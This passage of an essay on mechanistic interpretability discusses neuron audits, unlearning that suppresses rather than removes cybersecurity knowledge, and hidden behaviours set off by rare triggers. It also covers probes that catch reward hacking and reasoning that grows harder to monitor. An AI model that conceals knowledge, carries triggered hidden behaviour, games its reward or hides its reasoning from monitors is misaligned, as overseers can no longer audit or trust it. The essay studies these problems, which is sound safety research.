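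Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which narrowed the search from hundreds of thousands of neurons to those that had changed. Real audits may lack this advantage. If a model acquired a bad behaviour during its original training, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

### Knowledge that a model seems to have forgotten

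Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to break into computer systems, through further training called unlearning. They usually check the result with multiple-choice questions, but a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it remains and the model no longer gives the answers.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. 凤凰网 reports that some got only about 25% right when they had to choose between A, B, C and D, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

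This is the strongest evidence that most of the methods hide knowledge, and it doesn't use neurons. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without examining the models' internals. Hughes's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a Microsoft study that recovered supposedly forgotten facts by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. It succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost. Accuracy on other facts, which nobody could infer from the first set, returned to 88% of its original level.

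The neurons helped explain how the unlearning methods hide knowledge. With four of the methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the model appears to work out the answer in its middle layers, but neurons near the output that are active on all kinds of text seem to suppress it. Unlearning made these neurons' activations 3 to 50 times stronger, and up to hundreds of times stronger with TAR.

Other methods work more like a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that a particular kind of input sets off. In this case, text about cybersecurity sets off the mechanism, which disrupts the model's computation. These methods looked most successful on the ordinary test.

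The researchers tested these accounts by undoing the changes. In several models, they restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers came first again. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. The right answer then came first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. The second experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but not for explanations based on single neurons, because a direction can involve many neurons.

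Shone and Dunlap had also tried to remove facts through the neurons that help to recall them. For 15 of 18 facts, this required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they interfered with the neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez. It apparently still retrieved that the author was a famous Latin American writer, but not which one. Most of the unlearned models, by contrast, still ranked the right answer first.

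### How complete an explanation has to be

Some researchers want to use interpretability to rule out dangerous mechanisms in a model, which would take a nearly complete account of it. Others think approximate accounts are already useful, or that if they aren't, more complete ones are unlikely to be useful either.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from about 2023 between researchers, contains a strong argument for demanding complete explanations. Researchers can score an explanation by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. But simple abilities such as grammar account for most of a language model's performance, so an explanation can score well without covering anything that makes the model dangerous.

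An explanation that recovers 98% of a model's performance may still miss everything the model can do that an older one can't. Suppose a program that predicts text using only word frequencies has a loss of 7, an old model has a loss of 2.1 and a new one has a loss of 2.0. An explanation of the new model with a loss of 2.1 recovers 4.9 of the 5 points between the program and the new model, but it predicts text no better than the old model. One speaker in the dialogue estimates that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform at about the level of GPT-3.5, and puts the threshold for large models at around 99%.

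Explanations at the time were far below that. Some attention heads copy repeated phrases, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. The speakers estimate that code for the strict version of this rule would recover only 10% to 20% of what such a head does. One of the best explanations of a single head, in GPT-2 small, recovered 77%, and a more specific version of it recovered 30% to 40%.

Scores can make autoencoders look better than they are for the same reason. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. This estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and a study of circuits needs several.

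Another speaker in the dialogue replies that an explanation can be useful if it covers an important part of what a model does, or even just the gist. The speaker adds that the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may lie in a few crucial places, which a researcher could study without explaining 99% of the model. Replacing a part also disturbs the rest of the model, so the test itself may cause some of the lost performance. I find the first two points convincing for someone investigating a known problem, but they don't help someone who wants to show that no problem exists, because that person doesn't know which places are crucial.

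Nanda no longer expects to reach that goal. He told Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking. In a published plan, Smith, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind recommend choosing a measurable task, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and designing new methods only when these fail.

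An earlier experiment shows both why approximate understanding is attractive and why such baselines are needed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from their biographies but also relied on their gender. They picked out and removed features that seemed related to gender, which made the classifier rely less on gender. They didn't need a complete account of the model, or labelled examples that separated gender from profession. But a simple method that deletes tokens from the text also worked well on the same task, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

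*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this way of judging research will gradually displace work aimed at understanding. Interpretability methods need more resources than methods that only look at a model's outputs, so if researchers judge both on the same tasks, they will keep only the work that beats the baseline, even if it explains nothing. The essay says researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

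The baselines may also get worse as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, methods that read what a model writes could lose their lead over methods that examine its internals. A comparison from 2025 may then be a poor guide to which methods deserve investment.

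### What it would take to show that something is absent

Unlearning is a useful test case because the developer claims that the model no longer has certain knowledge, such as how to attack computers. A low multiple-choice score seemed to support that claim, but the model could answer again after researchers changed the questions, retrained it a little or altered a few dozen neurons. If one of these methods had failed, that would have ruled out only one way of recovering the knowledge.

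A description of every neuron could in principle support a stronger claim, since it would cover all the neurons instead of a sample of questions. Existing descriptions fall short of this. Cammarata counts a few per cent of neuron poles as not yet understood, and a dangerous mechanism could be among them. The other descriptions mostly concern strong activations, and even for those, the simulations by Tigges and colleagues repaired only some of the repairable damage.

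Descriptions based on ordinary text can also miss rare triggers. Suppose a neuron has a second function triggered by a particular phrase that appears, on average, once in a trillion tokens. A collection of 10 billion tokens would have a 99% chance of not containing the phrase. Ruling out such a function would require an argument from the weights that holds for all inputs, like the compact proofs for very small models.

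Even perfect descriptions of all the neurons might not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons for the functions they already had. The model that writes about Israeli food in 2027 could do so with one set of neurons for dates and another for cooking, and the descriptions of both could be accurate and harmless. The hidden behaviour would be in the connection between them. To rule it out, an investigator would have to check what the neurons do in combination, and include attention, which carries information about the date to the place where the model is writing about food. According to inneratom-ai, a large model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token, so nobody could check all the combinations one by one.

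Narrower claims are more realistic. An investigator could show that a model doesn't use a mechanism on a specified set of inputs by ablating the mechanism and finding that the behaviour stays the same. They could also show that every known route to a forbidden answer is blocked. Neuron descriptions can help find these routes, but either claim would cover only the specified inputs or the known routes.

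### Tools that work without explaining

Usefulness can also be a misleading test of whether an explanation is right. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* described probes that detect when a model is getting a reward by cheating at its task. The probes rely on a clear signal in the model's activations and are efficient enough to use in real time. Someone could run such a probe without knowing how the model produces the signal. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

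Changing a model successfully doesn't require an explanation either. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* located "safety neurons" in several language models by comparing neurons' activations, without describing what any of them responds to. Patching in the activations of about 5% of the neurons was enough to restore most of a model's safe behaviour. This shows that the neurons affect safety, but not what each one contributes.

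A correct explanation can also have no practical use. Yip and colleagues explained how a network adds numbers on a 59-hour clock, but anyone who needs the answer can calculate it with one line of code. Their explanation still lets people predict something the network's outputs alone don't show. For example, if someone removed all the neurons with phases in one half of the circle, the wrong answers would no longer cancel out properly.
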